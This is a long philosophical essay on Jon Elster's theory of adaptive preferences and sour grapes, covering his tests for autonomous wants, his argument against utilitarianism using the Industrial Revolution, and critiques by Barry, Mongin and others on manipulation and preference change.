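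By-products are a serious obstacle to the most ambitious forms of deliberate planning. According to Mongin, Elster held that one can't will an absence of will, and a person striving to have no desires does seem to have at least the desire to be without them. Wanting one particular thing less is a more modest aim, and the journalist achieved it by taking an interest in the town council. She would probably have failed if she had sat at her desk trying not to want the other job, since she would have had to keep thinking about it.

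But she took up the council for the sake of her peace of mind. If peace of mind is a by-product in Elster's strict sense, it should come only to a reporter who went to the meetings for some other reason, such as getting the news. Did knowing her own motive spoil the effect?

The British political philosopher Brian Barry, who reviewed Elster's book in the London Review of Books in 1983, thought such knowledge need not spoil anything. He found the chapter charming and the basic idea of by-products sound, but thought Elster had taken it too far. Elster had doubted, for example, that a visit to Calcutta could affect someone self-centred enough to go there in order to feel, and not only understand, his duty to humanity. Barry saw such a trip as merely a dramatic version of what everybody does all the time, which is to deliberately seek out or avoid upsetting experiences.

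Barry's other example was jury service. Tocqueville valued it mainly because it educated the jurors, and Elster thought jurors wouldn't get this benefit if they believed it was the main purpose of the proceedings. Barry agreed that jurors will learn nothing unless they take seriously their duty to reach a correct verdict, but he saw no reason why they couldn't do that while believing that the main point of concentrating on the verdict was to become educated. He thought Elster often failed to distinguish what is mentally difficult from what is psychologically impossible.

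Barry and Elster agreed that the juror must really try to get the verdict right, but disagreed about whether she can do so for the sake of something else. Both relied only on examples, but Barry's view fits much ordinary experience. People join choirs to make friends and, within a few months, care a great deal about the singing. They still remember why they joined, and remembering doesn't seem to do any harm.

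His reply works less well for Stendhal. Being natural partly consists in not managing the impression one makes, so someone who still manages it hasn't yet succeeded, however good he is at mental gymnastics. But preferring one job to another doesn't depend on lacking a purpose. The journalist's plan seems coherent, and whether it works depends on what she is like and how interesting the council turns out to be. Elster's idea of by-products therefore limits how she can change her wants more than whether she can.

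### When the second-order desire is the problem

Even a plan that works may not make a person's wants their own. Elster conceded in 1982 that some second-order wants are not autonomous, and gave the example of being addicted to will-power. A man might give up each pleasure as soon as he notices that he enjoys it, first sugar, then music, then the company of his friends. This is character planning, because he acts on a second-order desire each time, but he would seem no more in charge of himself than the person who can't resist novelty.

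Elster didn't think such cases were centrally important. He added that his claim was about changes in the degree of autonomy: character planning may improve people's welfare without making them less autonomous than they were. The man addicted to will-power is no counterexample, since he presumably lacked autonomy in this respect before he gave up sugar.

A more ordinary case is harder to dismiss. Suppose that, some months after the national paper turned her down, the journalist comes to despise ambition purely out of sour grapes, and so sets out to rid herself of whatever ambition she has left. She sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a second-order desire, as Elster required. Yet that desire arose behind her back. Someone who looked only at the last year of her life would say that she had planned her preference for the weekly, though someone who looked a little further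 back might call it adaptive.

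## Elster's tests for autonomous wants and his case against utilitarianism

Whether the journalist's contempt for ambition spoils her plan depends on whether that contempt was autonomous, roughly meaning that it was her own. Elster never found a definition of autonomy that would settle such cases. In the 1982 essay, he wrote that he could list many mechanisms that shape people's wants in a non-autonomous way, but he could not confidently say that a want shaped by none of them was therefore autonomous.

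In the book's first chapter, Elster proposed that autonomy is for desires what judgement is for beliefs. People use judgement to arrive at rational beliefs, which rest on the available evidence. This comparison describes the role of autonomy but doesn't identify which desires are autonomous. According to Colburn, Elster considered defining autonomous desires as those that people have deliberately chosen, acquired or modified, but rejected the idea. That definition would exclude many desires, including the old gardener's love of vegetables.

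He settled for treating autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning whatever is left once one has eliminated the desires shaped by the mechanisms on a short list of bad ones. Barry, in the London Review of Books, thought this was the right way to proceed, because it is easier to say what makes a desire irrational than what makes it rational. (Colburn later objected that it is circular.)

A residual definition of autonomy depends on having a complete list of the causes that make a desire non-autonomous. Suppose a man has a fever and suddenly wants to give away all his furniture. If fevers aren't on the list, his desire counts as autonomous until someone adds them. Elster seems to have seen this problem in 1982, when he declined to say that whatever escaped his list was autonomous. A year later he adopted the residual definition, but only for the purposes of the book.

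### Being free to do otherwise

Even without a definition, Elster could try to detect adaptive preferences in particular. His first test came from a discussion of freedom. If being free means being able to do what one wants, a prisoner can become free by losing the wish to leave. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin rejected this, and came close to measuring freedom by the number and importance of the things a person is free to do, whether or not the person wants to do them. Elster preferred an intermediate view, that a free man is free to do everything he *autonomously* wants to do. A prisoner who trained himself, like a Stoic, to want only what his cell allows might have some claim to be free, but one who had merely become resigned to it would not.

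Elster's test is to ask whether the person could have done otherwise. If someone wants to do x and is free either to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped the want. For example, a man may want to go to church only because the law obliges everyone to go, but that can't be the reason if he knows he is free to stay at home. He may still have acquired the wish in some other disreputable way, or because someone talked him into it, but it isn't sour grapes.

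Elster thought that wanting things one can't have is also evidence, though weaker, that one's other wants are autonomous. Suppose churchgoing is compulsory, and the man also wants to emigrate and to publish a newspaper, both of which the law forbids. He evidently doesn't adjust his wants to fit the law, so he probably doesn't want to go to church just because the law requires it. Elster concluded that, of two people who are otherwise alike, the one who wants to do more things that he isn't free to do is freer, or at least more likely to be free.

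The freedom-to-do-otherwise test detects an adaptive want only if one already suspects which missing option caused it. The journalist was free to take or turn down the job at the weekly, so her wish to work there passes the test, even in the version of the story where she talked herself out of wanting the national paper. Her want fails only when it is described as a comparison, as wanting to work at the weekly *rather than the national paper*, because she was not free to choose the national paper.

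Elster noticed a related difficulty when he turned from freedom to welfare. People can nearly always decline to consume something, so being able to decline it shows little about why they want it. He relied on probabilities instead. The fewer options people have, and the less their wants go beyond those options, the more likely it is that the options shaped the wants. He thought one may suspect adaptation even when a person has many options, if the best of them is also what that person wants most in the world.

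### The civilian, the prisoner and the guard

A successful Stoic also wants nothing better than what he has, however, and Elster didn't want to convict the Stoic. Since direct evidence about how a want arose is usually missing, he looked for a difference in the preferences themselves. "Quite tentatively", he suggested a condition that autonomous preferences should meet. Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets, and let P₁ and P₂ stand for the strict preferences that a person has when facing each of them. Then there should be no two options x and y, feasible or not, such that

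x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

When the feasible set changes, a preference may fade into indifference, and indifference may become a preference, but no preference may reverse. A woman who prefers sailing to surfing may become indifferent between them when she moves inland, since she can now do neither, and she may start to prefer one hill path to another. But the move gives her no reason to start preferring surfing to sailing. In Elster's own example, the fox who turns away from the grapes should not also reverse his preference for raspberries over strawberries.

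His main illustration, which he called conjectural, is much grimmer. A man who is living as a free civilian thinks about concentration camps and decides that he would rather be a prisoner in one than a guard. His ranking is

civilian ≻ prisoner ≻ guard.

Then he finds himself in a camp, where he can be a prisoner or a guard but can't go home. His ranking becomes

guard ≻ civilian ≻ prisoner.

There are three pairs to check:

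| Pair | While he can be a civilian | Once he can't | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and prisoner | civilian ≻ prisoner | civilian ≻ prisoner | None |
| Prisoner and guard | prisoner ≻ guard | guard ≻ prisoner | Reversal |
| Civilian and guard | civilian ≻ guard | guard ≻ civilian | Reversal |

He has two reversals, and either alone would violate the condition. He might explain the reversal between prisoner and guard by saying he hadn't realised how terrible it was to be a prisoner. He would find it harder to explain in the same way why he now prefers being a guard to being a free civilian, because he already knew well what civilian life was like.

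Suppose that the camp had changed him differently, and that he now ranked the three lives

civilian ∼ prisoner ≻ guard.

He would still rather be a civilian or a prisoner than a guard. The only change is that he once preferred being a civilian to being a prisoner and is now indifferent between them, which the condition allows. He has stopped minding the loss of his freedom. Elster said that such a ranking would be evidence of "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

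In both of his original rankings, the man's favourite option is one he can have. Elster's suspicion of people who want exactly what is available would therefore apply equally to him before and after his arrival, whereas the no-reversal condition detects the change.

But the condition also counts against people who seem to have done nothing wrong. The journalist who deliberately learned to enjoy her job completely reversed her preference and came to favour the weekly over the national paper. In the invented figures, she raised her satisfaction with the weekly from 6 to 11, when 10 would have left her indifferent between the two. Elster would have said that she had upgraded the weekly beyond what her situation called for, but it is hard to see why that makes her less autonomous than she would have been at 10. A labourer who moves to the city and learns that he likes it better has also reversed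 a preference, and Elster thought that ethics requires changes of that kind. The condition would also miss adaptation that stopped at indifference. A reversal is therefore little more than a reason to look into how someone's preferences changed.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Elster wanted to distinguish autonomous wants from adaptive ones because he thought utilitarians couldn't. Utilitarians often represent a person's wants by numbers, called utilities, and assign higher numbers to the options the person prefers. These numbers can carry more or less information.

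If utility is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters. Giving three holidays the utilities 3, 2 and 1 is the same as giving them 100, 2 and 1, because both put the holidays in the same order. Adding one person's numbers to another's therefore makes no sense. An ordinal utilitarian has to combine rankings by some rule, such as ranking x above y if more people prefer x to y than y to x.

If utility is cardinal, the size of the numbers matters as well. In the classical version that Elster discussed, one can also compare the numbers between people, add them up, and choose the option with the largest total.

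### Was the Industrial Revolution a good thing?

Historians have long argued over whether people in Britain were better or worse off in 1850 than in 1750. They look mainly at real wages, illness, death rates and employment. Elster agreed that these matter, but thought that anyone interested in welfare should also ask what people wanted, since their wants might have grown faster than their means of satisfying them. He imagined three states of society:

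- x is Britain before industrialisation.
- y is industrial Britain as it turned out.
- z is a possible Britain in which industrialisation brings larger benefits, or brings them to more people.

He assumed that people's wants depend on which state they live in, and stated his assumptions without figures. The ones below are invented to fit them. For simplicity everyone is alike, so each number is the utility of a typical person:

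| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Judged by industrial wants | 3 | 8 | 14 |

Before industrialisation people get 10, and in their own view they already live in the best of the three states. Afterwards they get 8. They would hate to go back, since life in x would now give them only 3, but they can also imagine z, and not having it frustrates them so much that they are worse off than before. Elster thought this quite plausible. People say that they were happier before they got some new thing and would be miserable without it now.

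An ordinal utilitarian has only two rankings to work with, x ≻ y ≻ z before and z ≻ y ≻ x after. Voting doesn't help, because everybody agrees at each date. The utilitarian also can't compare the 10 with the 8, since ordinal numbers from two different rankings have no common scale. Elster concluded that the ordinal utilitarian has no grounds for recommending anything. He held that a theory of justice should guide people in most important choices, and that calling x and y equally good doesn't help unless they really are equally good. In his preface to Elster's book, Richard Holton describes the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit, so whatever anyone does will satisfy them.

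A cardinal utilitarian can decide, because 10 is more than 8, and must conclude that industrialisation was a mistake. Elster found this unacceptable. He believed that industrialisation had freed people from adaptive preferences, which is why they now wanted z even though they couldn't have it. They became both more frustrated and more autonomous, but the cardinal utilitarian counts only the frustration. The verdict would be the same if the figure for y were 9.99, however much autonomy people had gained. Elster thought that a gain in autonomy must sometimes be worth a loss of welfare. He argued that people who adapt their preferences are in effect tranquillising themselves, and that nobody wants to solve social problems by handing out huge doses of tranquillisers.

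Elster argued against utilitarianism that autonomy may be worth more frustration than is ideal for happiness. This goes beyond his view that happiness requires some frustration, which a utilitarian could accept while aiming for the ideal amount. He also thought that the pursuit of material goods eventually turns into something like addiction, though not in the early stages of industrialisation.

The argument against the cardinal utilitarian rests on a moral intuition, and a utilitarian can reject that intuition and side with the contented villagers. Elster admitted that the role of such intuitions isn't well understood. If they vary between cultures, it is unclear why they should count for or against a theory meant to apply to everyone, and if they don't, they may just be a product of biology. Still, he didn't see how a theory of justice could do without them. The intuition is strong in the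 case of tranquillisers but weaker in the case of the villagers, because to share it there one must believe that they were resigned to village life and didn't simply like it.

### Barry and Mongin on the example

Mongin pointed out that Elster's own tests give conflicting results in this case. People in industrial Britain want z, which is out of reach, and Elster took that as a sign that their wants are autonomous. But they also used to prefer x to y and now prefer y to x, which violates the no-reversal condition.

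Elster could reply that the condition compares two sets of preferences, and a reversal doesn't show which of them to distrust. In the camp it is natural to distrust the later preferences, while in the Industrial Revolution Elster distrusted the earlier ones, and the wish for z gives him some reason to. But he would then have to concede that the condition alone can't identify anyone's preferences as adaptive.

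Mongin also doubted that people could have all the preferences that Elster ascribed to them. The 7 and the 6 in the table represent what someone in 1750 thought of an industrial society that nobody had yet seen, so Elster was assuming that the villagers could foresee it. A cardinal utilitarian could do without these figures and compare only the 10 with the 8, each of which concerns a life that people actually led at the time. Mongin saw needing so much less information as an advantage of standard utilitarianism.

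Barry was more troubled by the hundred years between 1750 and 1850. Hardly anyone was alive at both dates, so it is unclear whose preferences the ordinal utilitarian should compare. One could match each person in 1850 with a counterpart in 1750, but the population had grown, so many people would be left over. In the London Review of Books, Barry imagined asking someone in 1850 whether they would rather be themselves as they were or themselves in the situation of Joe Higgins, who lived around 1750. They might well answer that they would find his life tough, but that it would probably have been all right if they had grown up as Joe Higgins. Barry didn't see why that answer should decide anything. It would be more sensible to ask whether Higgins was happier than they were, but that question isn't about anyone's preference ranking, so an ordinal utilitarian can't use it.

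This is a good objection to the example, but Elster could have avoided it by choosing a shorter period. A couple who left their village for a Manchester cotton mill at twenty-five would have held both rankings themselves, one before the move and one after. Even without Joe Higgins, an ordinal utilitarian asking whether the move was good for them would face the same two conflicting answers.

Barry also objected to the cardinal half of the argument. He thought Elster was assuming that people's wants are well satisfied when few go unsatisfied, whereas one could instead count how many are satisfied. Suppose a villager wants five things and has them all, while a mill worker wants twelve and has eight. The mill worker has four more frustrated wants than the villager, but also three more satisfied ones. A utilitarian who counted satisfied wants would prefer the mill worker's life and would agree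 with Elster about industrialisation. Barry's point doesn't remove the problem altogether, because Elster could restore the conflict by supposing that the mill worker has only four of the twelve things. But it shows that growing frustration doesn't by itself make total welfare fall.

### The gap Elster left open

Elster himself raised a further difficulty. Like the American soldiers, people in industrial Britain may have been frustrated because they expected too much rather than because they wanted more, and a utilitarian might then discount their frustration. Suppose the typical person gets only 8 in y because they wrongly believe that z is coming soon. With more realistic expectations they might get 11, and a cardinal utilitarian would then prefer y to x, as Elster did.

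In practice it would be very hard to find out which explanation is right. Elster thought that people who dismiss their chances in a static society become almost certain of success once mobility passes a certain threshold. The more they expect to get ahead, the more they want to, and this desire raises their expectations further. That would make it hard to measure how much frustration came from false hopes and how much from new wants.

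Elster gave the utilitarian two replies. He doubted that anyone's acceptance of a moral theory should depend on facts of this kind, and he suspected that people might be acutely dissatisfied even if they knew their chances were modest. But he was not fully confident in either reply. He acknowledged that "there is a gap in my argument" and left readers to judge how serious it was.

The first reply seems better. If utilitarianism is supposed to be true in every possible case, Elster needs only one case in which people have accurate expectations, want more than before, and are both more frustrated and more autonomous as a result. Such a case is easy to describe, whether or not Manchester was one. The gap matters more to anyone using his argument to judge the actual Industrial Revolution, since they need to know what caused the frustration.

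### Why ethics needs history

Elster described his criticism of utilitarianism as backward-looking, because it concerned where wants come from. He knew of two other ways to avoid taking people's wants as given. Sen had proposed consulting people's preferences about their preferences, which Elster thought useful for some purposes but not a general solution. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas hoped that people would revise their wants through rational public discussion until they all agreed. Elster objected that they might agree only because dissenters find it uncomfortable to hold out, and cited psychological evidence that minorities do give in for this reason. One would still have to look back at how the agreement came about.

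Elster also considered the shortcut of collecting people's past preferences without investigating what had caused them. If someone's preferences shifted every time their options did, one could suspect them of sour grapes. He thought this would give only a rough indication, since a person may adapt at one time of life and not at another.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick had already argued that one can't tell whether a distribution of property is just without knowing how people came to own what they own. Aristotle had held that, before blaming someone who can't act otherwise now, one should ask whether they had a choice earlier. Elster applied this historical approach to wants. Because adaptive preferences matter morally, and people's present preferences don't always reveal whether they are adaptive, he concluded that "ethics needs history". An official deciding whether to change an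 inheritance law would therefore have to find out whether the women of a village want land and, if they don't, how they came not to want it.

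## What Elster said about wants deliberately instilled by others

If the women of a village don't want land because landowners paid a preacher for twenty years to tell girls that owning fields was shameful, their preference was deliberately instilled. Elster called this kind of influence the deliberate manipulation of wants by other people, and in 1982 he distinguished it from both sour grapes and character planning. He wrote that when people want only the little they can get, others may have induced that preference because they had an interest in keeping them content. But he didn't think this was usually the right explanation.

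### Lukes and the power to shape desires

Elster began with a 1974 passage by the British political theorist Steven Lukes. Lukes held that A can exercise power over B by getting B to do what B doesn't want to do, and also by shaping what B wants. He asked whether it wasn't "the supreme exercise of power" to get other people to have the desires you want them to have.

An employer who stops a strike by threatening to sack workers must be ready to threaten them again next year, but if she can get them not to want a strike, she may never have to threaten anyone. Lukes added that we don't need *Brave New World* for examples, because people control each other's thoughts in more mundane ways, through information, the mass media and socialisation.

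Elster found Lukes's claim ambiguous. Lukes might have meant that rulers deliberately produce certain desires in their subjects, which would be a purposive explanation of those desires. Or he might have meant only that the subjects' desires benefit the rulers. In that case, Elster wanted to know whether these benefits were also supposed to explain the desires, which would be a functional explanation.

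Suppose a mill owner founds a football club, and his workers come to care so much about football that they stop going to union meetings. If he founded the club to draw them away from the union, he has done what Lukes described. If he did it because he loves football, he gains just as much, but he never set out to change what his workers wanted.

A sociologist might say that the club exists because it keeps the workers quiet, whatever the owner intended. Elster would ask how keeping them quiet helps to keep the club going. Perhaps mill owners drop any charity that is followed by a strike and continue the others, without asking why some of them work. That would be a real explanation, but by Mongin's reasoning the owners' habit would then fully explain why the club continues, and calling the club's effect *beneficial* would add nothing.

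This possibility deserves more attention than Elster gave it. Owners with such a habit don't intend to change anyone's desires, so they aren't manipulators in his sense. But their benefit isn't a coincidence either, because they would have dropped the club if the workers' love of football had led to strikes.

In a passage of *Ulysses and the Sirens* that Mongin quotes, Elster had written that sociologists typically assume that society has made people very different from one another, whereas economists tend to think that people want much the same things and differ mainly in their opportunities. An economist would therefore guess that the workers don't strike because they can't afford to, and a sociologist would guess that they don't strike because they grew up among people who disapproved of it. The sour grapes explanation combines these ideas, since it holds that the workers don't *want*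 to strike because they can't afford to.

### Can rulers do it on purpose?

Elster rejected the purposive explanation because of Veyne's work, and he found the functional explanation no more plausible. He granted that rulers can induce beliefs and values that serve their own interests, but only if they aren't trying to. He wrote that from the rulers' point of view, their subjects' states of mind are by-products, which people can bring about only while aiming at something else.

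For example, a rich man in an ancient city might pay for public games because he thinks his rank calls for splendour, and the crowd might come to adore him. But if he pays for the games in order to be adored, people may notice and decide he is trying to buy them.

In a footnote, Elster mentioned that Farber wrote in 1976 of "willing what cannot be willed" but applied the idea only to states that people try to produce in themselves, such as belief, sleep and happiness. Elster extended it to people who try to produce states in others by command. He referred to the Palo Alto psychiatrists' work on paradoxical orders to love, to be spontaneous or to disobey. A son whose father orders him to disobey can't disobey simply by following the order, because that would be obedience.

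But rulers don't have to give orders. A man trying to fall asleep can't hide his aim from himself, which is part of what keeps him awake. Someone else who wants to send him to sleep can easily hide that aim, for example by reading to him from a dull book. Similarly, the rich man may need to keep the crowd from noticing that he wants to be adored, but he can still want it and plan for it. Elster's condition therefore seems too strong, since even if rulers have to conceal what they are trying to do, it doesn't follow that they mustn't try.

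Elster came close to admitting this later, in *The Market and the Forum*, an essay on democratic politics. He discussed constitutions that educate citizens as a by-product. He argued that the people who draft a constitution can't coherently give this as their reason in public, but allowed that they may secretly have it in mind. If they can secretly aim at a by-product in other people, a tyrant presumably can too. In the same essay he mentioned the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that politicians shape and manipulate what voters want. He set Schumpeter's theory aside as unsuited to his purpose, but conceded that theories of that type were closer to the actual political process.

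If rulers don't usually produce their subjects' contentment on purpose, something else must explain it. Elster thought that subjects come to want less because this relieves their own frustration. Their frustration would also endanger their rulers, but he didn't think this danger explained the change.

Explaining contentment by relief doesn't rule out manipulation, because a ruler who understands sour grapes can use it. Suppose he closes the universities to the poor because he expects that they will soon stop wanting to study. Their wish fades without any persuasion because it hurts to want what they can't have, just as it might have if the universities had burned down by accident. Their new preference is adaptive, because it results from the closure, but the ruler also set out to produce it. Elster distinguished sour grapes from manipulation by saying that sour grapes is endogenous, and this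 case is hard to fit into that distinction. The ruler does to his subjects what Mongin's soldier did to himself by asking for a posting to the front.

### Condemned "out of hand"

Elster dealt with manipulation in one sentence when he discussed the ethics of preference change. He wrote that one can condemn deliberate manipulation "out of hand" on grounds of autonomy, and possibly also on grounds of welfare. He presumably added "possibly" because a skilful manipulator might leave people very satisfied, for example by getting them to love what they already have.

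Elster had said a little more about this when he discussed Berlin's view of freedom. Berlin had argued that if freedom meant having one's desires satisfied, he could make people free, himself included, by conditioning them to lose any desire he had decided not to satisfy, which he thought absurd. Elster agreed that conditioning other people doesn't make them free, because he regarded it as manipulation. So a prisoner whose jailer has conditioned him not to want to leave isn't free, though a prisoner who trained himself not to want to, as a Stoic would, perhaps is.

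Elster thought that if a want resulted from manipulation, it followed that the want wasn't fully autonomous, and he gave no further argument. His tests for autonomous wants wouldn't have helped him much. If a salesman manipulates someone into wanting a car, she may still be free not to buy it, so her want would pass the test of freedom to do otherwise. The no-reversal condition compares a person's preferences under two different feasible sets, so it doesn't apply if the salesman changes what she wants but not her options.

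Elster's later essay *The Market and the Forum* raises a further problem. It lists a few processes that prevent preferences from being autonomous. People may adapt to what is possible, to what others do or to what they have done in the past, or they may react against any of these. Elster wrote that the source of the change in all such cases is outside the person. The list includes sour grapes, which in 1982 he had called endogenous to distinguish it from manipulation. He didn't mention manipulation, although it seems the most obvious example of an outside source.

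One can reconcile the two texts by taking "endogenous" to mean that nobody else designed the change. The fox stops wanting the grapes because the vine is too high, which is a cause outside him, but nobody intended that effect. On this reading, manipulation differs from sour grapes only because someone meant the change to happen. That is a good reason to condemn the manipulator, who has wronged another person, but a weaker reason to think that the victim's new wants are less autonomous than the fox's. Elster's verdict that one can condemn manipulation out of hand seems right about what the manipulator did, but he needed a separate argument about the victim's wants.

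### Ruin by a series of improvements

Elster's example of the person obsessed with novelty, which he based on von Weizsäcker's *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971), involves no manipulator, but it shows how one could work. Suppose that the two goods are coffee and sugar, measured in kilos, and that the person is a woman who always wants more of whichever she has less of:

| | Coffee | Sugar | Total | What she now wants more of |
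|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 | Coffee |
| After one exchange | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.25 | Sugar |
| After two exchanges | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | Coffee |
| After three exchanges | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.625 | Sugar |

In each exchange, she increases her supply of the good she is short of by half and gives up two thirds of the other. She ends up with less of both coffee and sugar, so we can see that she has lost without adding the two together. If she continues, every two exchanges halve what she has, and after ten she has a sixteenth of a kilo left.

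At the start she wanted more coffee, so she would have refused to go straight from the first row to the last, which has less coffee. She reaches the last row only because each exchange changes what she wants next.

In Elster's version the changes happen to the person, and nobody gains from them. But suppose a trader notices the woman's habit and offers her these three exchanges. He gives her 0.625 kilos of goods in total and receives 2 kilos from her, so he is 1.375 kilos better off. He doesn't have to lie to or threaten her, and at each exchange she can truthfully say that she prefers what she is getting.

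If the trader merely accepts exchanges that she proposes, he profits from a taste he did nothing to encourage. If he offers her coffee *because* having it will make her want sugar, he is shaping her wants on purpose, though only by changing what she has. Noggle (2021) observes in *Manipulation in politics* that people use the word "manipulation" both for tactics that influence someone's state of mind and for tactics that change their situation. Offering the coffee for this reason does both, since it changes her situation in order to influence her state of mind.

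Elster noted that a very conservative person might have the opposite trouble, refusing to go back up the table because each step up reduces whichever good they have more of. With 3/8 of a kilo of coffee and 1/4 of sugar, they would turn down 1/4 of coffee and 3/4 of sugar, since they would lose some coffee. Elster thought this attitude was similar to sour grapes, because it means systematically overrating whatever one has most of. The trader couldn't ruin such a person as he ruined the woman, but someone who wanted to keep them poor could do so by making sure every improvement on offer took away a little of what they were used to.

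Von Weizsäcker drew a more favourable conclusion about adaptation. Looking back on his early work, he described the problem as how to evaluate an economic system with a measuring rod that changes with the system (von Weizsäcker 2005). In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) assumed that people's past consumption influences their preferences, and proved that sequences of improvements are acyclic if and only if preferences are adaptive. "Acyclic" means that no series of changes, each an improvement in the person's own eyes at the time, can lead back to where it began. The woman with the coffee fails this condition, because if someone gave her back her original 2 kilos after the third exchange, she would see that as a fourth improvement, even though it returned her to where she started.

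Von Weizsäcker calls preferences "adaptive" when they adapt to what people have consumed, not to what they can't have, so his theorem isn't directly about the fox. Elster thought that adaptation made people's preferences a poor guide to their welfare, whereas von Weizsäcker thought that economists could use changing preferences as a guide *because* they were adaptive. Both could be right, because even if it is hard to lead someone back to where they started through a series of changes they prefer, that doesn't show that they were wise to settle where they did.

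### Teachers, propagandists and Habermas

On a literal reading of Elster's summary, a music teacher who sets out to make her pupils love Bach is a manipulator, because she deliberately shapes their wants and the change begins with her rather than with them.

Elster can't have meant to condemn the music teacher out of hand, since he thought that ethics requires learning. But he never explained how she differs from the landowners' preacher. His test for learning, that the change should outlast a return to the old situation, doesn't distinguish them, because the pupils' love of Bach and the village women's shame about owning land may both last all their lives.

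Later philosophers have found the difference difficult too. Noggle says that the line between manipulation and persuasion is often obscure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, people often describe manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, which leaves open whether all such influence is manipulation. The music teacher doesn't coerce her pupils and doesn't argue with them much. Mostly she plays them the music and is visibly moved by it.

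Elster touched on honest argument when he criticised Habermas's hope that free public discussion would lead to unanimous agreement. In Elster's reconstruction, Habermas relied on two premises. The first is that nobody can argue in public for a policy just because it is good for himself, so everyone has to talk about the common good. The second is that people who keep talking this way will eventually mean it, much as Pascal thought that someone who acted like a believer would come to believe.

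Elster wanted to know why people who praise something in public would come to mean it. A councillor who privately doesn't care about a new park but has praised it in public for a year may come to want it because he is uncomfortable saying things he doesn't mean. Elster thought this explanation was dangerous for Habermas to use, since reducing dissonance doesn't tend to produce autonomous preferences. Habermas needs the councillor to want the park because the arguments have overcome his selfishness. Elster therefore distinguished two ways discussion can change what people want, but he gave no method for telling which had occurred.

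Elster was also suspicious of unanimity. In 1982, he wrote that one needn't assume force or manipulation to explain why a minority falls into line. Later he added that he would have more confidence in a democratic decision if some people had voted against it. A secret ballot would stop people from pretending to agree, but it wouldn't stop them from changing what they want once they see where the majority is heading. Nine members of a committee might all sincerely want the park, though each would have opposed it if one other member had done so first. Nobody deliberately instilled this desire in them, yet it is doubtful whether any of them wants the park autonomously.

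Habermas had suggested that free and rational discussion would be possible only in a society without political and economic domination. Elster doubted that rational argument alone could bring about such a society, and saw obvious objections to using force. He suggested that "irony, eloquence or propaganda" might be necessary, even though they involve less respect for the listener than ideal discussion. But a propagandist for free discussion deliberately shapes what other people want, and Elster had earlier thought one could condemn such shaping out of hand. He recognised that unsuitable means might corrupt the end, and that insisting on pure means might lead away from it. He called for a delicate balance between these dangers, but didn't say how much propaganda it would allow.

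## Objections to the causal criterion, 1983 to 2003

Propagandists may wrong the people whose desires they shape, but nobody wrongs the fox when he stops wanting the grapes. Any fault must therefore lie in his new preference or in how he acquired it. Elster thought the fault was that the preference came from a causal process the fox didn't direct. Over the next twenty years, critics argued that such an origin needn't be a fault, or that Elster had drawn the line between good and bad changes of preference in the wrong place.

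### Irrational or merely lucky

Elster wrote that all desires have causes, but that some desires and beliefs have "the wrong sort of causal history and hence are irrational". Barry, who quoted the sentence in the London Review of Books, agreed that Elster had to say something like this, since anyone who calls a want irrational merely because it has causes would have to call every want irrational.

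But Barry wanted to know what was wrong with the history of sour grapes in particular. As far as he could see, Elster's whole case was that adaptation is purely causal and happens behind the person's back. Planned wants have causes too, so why not call unplanned adaptation "non-rational but fortunate"? Barry supposed that most people tend to acquire a taste for what they can get and lose their taste for what they can't, and he saw no reason why they shouldn't. (He considered Dante an outstanding exception.)

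Barry's example was that people in Britain cared more for knick-knacks and less for poaching in 1850 than in 1750, presumably because ornaments had become easier to get and game harder. This change in preferences does not look irrational. Barry allowed that a fox who sincerely thinks the grapes are sour does look irrational, but he concluded that something further must make the fox so, and suggested self-delusion.

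Only some of the ways people come to terms with what they can't have involve self-delusion. The philosopher Luc Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, imagines a friend who flies from New York to Boston for work and is glad that her company doesn't make her take the train. A year later the company makes her take it, and she says the train is quite nice. She may have changed her beliefs, and now think that flying takes six hours from door to door, when she used to say four. She may have changed her tastes, and grown to like trains. Or she may have changed what Bovens calls her frame, and started to compare the carbon footprints of planes and trains. Only the change of belief has to involve self-delusion. A smoker who finds the shop closed and reflects that smoking is bad for him anyway is thinking of something he already knew to be true.

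Under Barry's suggestion, we can therefore fault the fox who has a false belief about the grapes, but not the one who sees that they are ripe and no longer cares for them. Barry might have been happy with that result, but Elster couldn't be, because the second fox's preference is the kind he meant by "adaptive".

I think Elster's best reply starts from his point that a wishful thinker may be right but would have held the same belief without any evidence. He could find a similar fault in the journalist who talked herself out of wanting to work for the national paper. She would have done so however good the paper was, so her preference doesn't depend on what the paper is like.

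*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) gives a more exact version of this reply. Suppose a woman choosing between an economical car and one with a more elegant interior puts fuel economy first because she has a long commute. Then she learns that she can't have the economical car. If she now decides that interiors matter more than fuel, she has made a mistake, because her commute is as long as before. She is treating the economical car's unavailability as if it affected how much fuel economy matters, though she has no false belief about either car. She could still sensibly give up on the economical car and buy the other one. Elster came close to this in the 1983 book, where he described people with sour grapes as changing, after the fact, the weights they give to the attributes of their options.

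This answers Barry where people have reasons for what they want, as they usually do when they choose a career or decide who ought to rule them. It works less well for a taste in knick-knacks. Someone who drifts from poaching to collecting china dogs may never have had reasons for either taste, and "non-rational but fortunate" seems the right description of that change.

Adapting is fortunate only if the better options really are closed. Bovens warns that people can cope too well. An underpaid man may develop simple tastes when he ought to ask for a raise, and someone with an abusive spouse may hope for better when they ought to call a lawyer. These cases don't defend Elster's criterion, though, because the underpaid man could make the same mistake deliberately, by reading Epictetus every evening to simplify his tastes.

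### What an economist can and can't describe

Mongin objected more to Elster's tools than to his conclusion. Elster had tried to state his broad theory of rationality while staying as close as possible to the economist's language of preferences and feasible sets.

Mongin saw some value in Elster's examples because some of them break economists' rule that preferences don't depend on which options are available. Under this rule, a diner who prefers fish to chicken when there is no lobster shouldn't start to prefer chicken to fish when lobster returns to the menu. An economist can therefore notice that something odd has happened to a person's preferences without a theory of drives, which gives Elster a partial answer to critics who think he relied entirely on causes. Mongin also thought the classification of preference changes was roughly good enough for a moral discussion of autonomy but disappointing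 as science.

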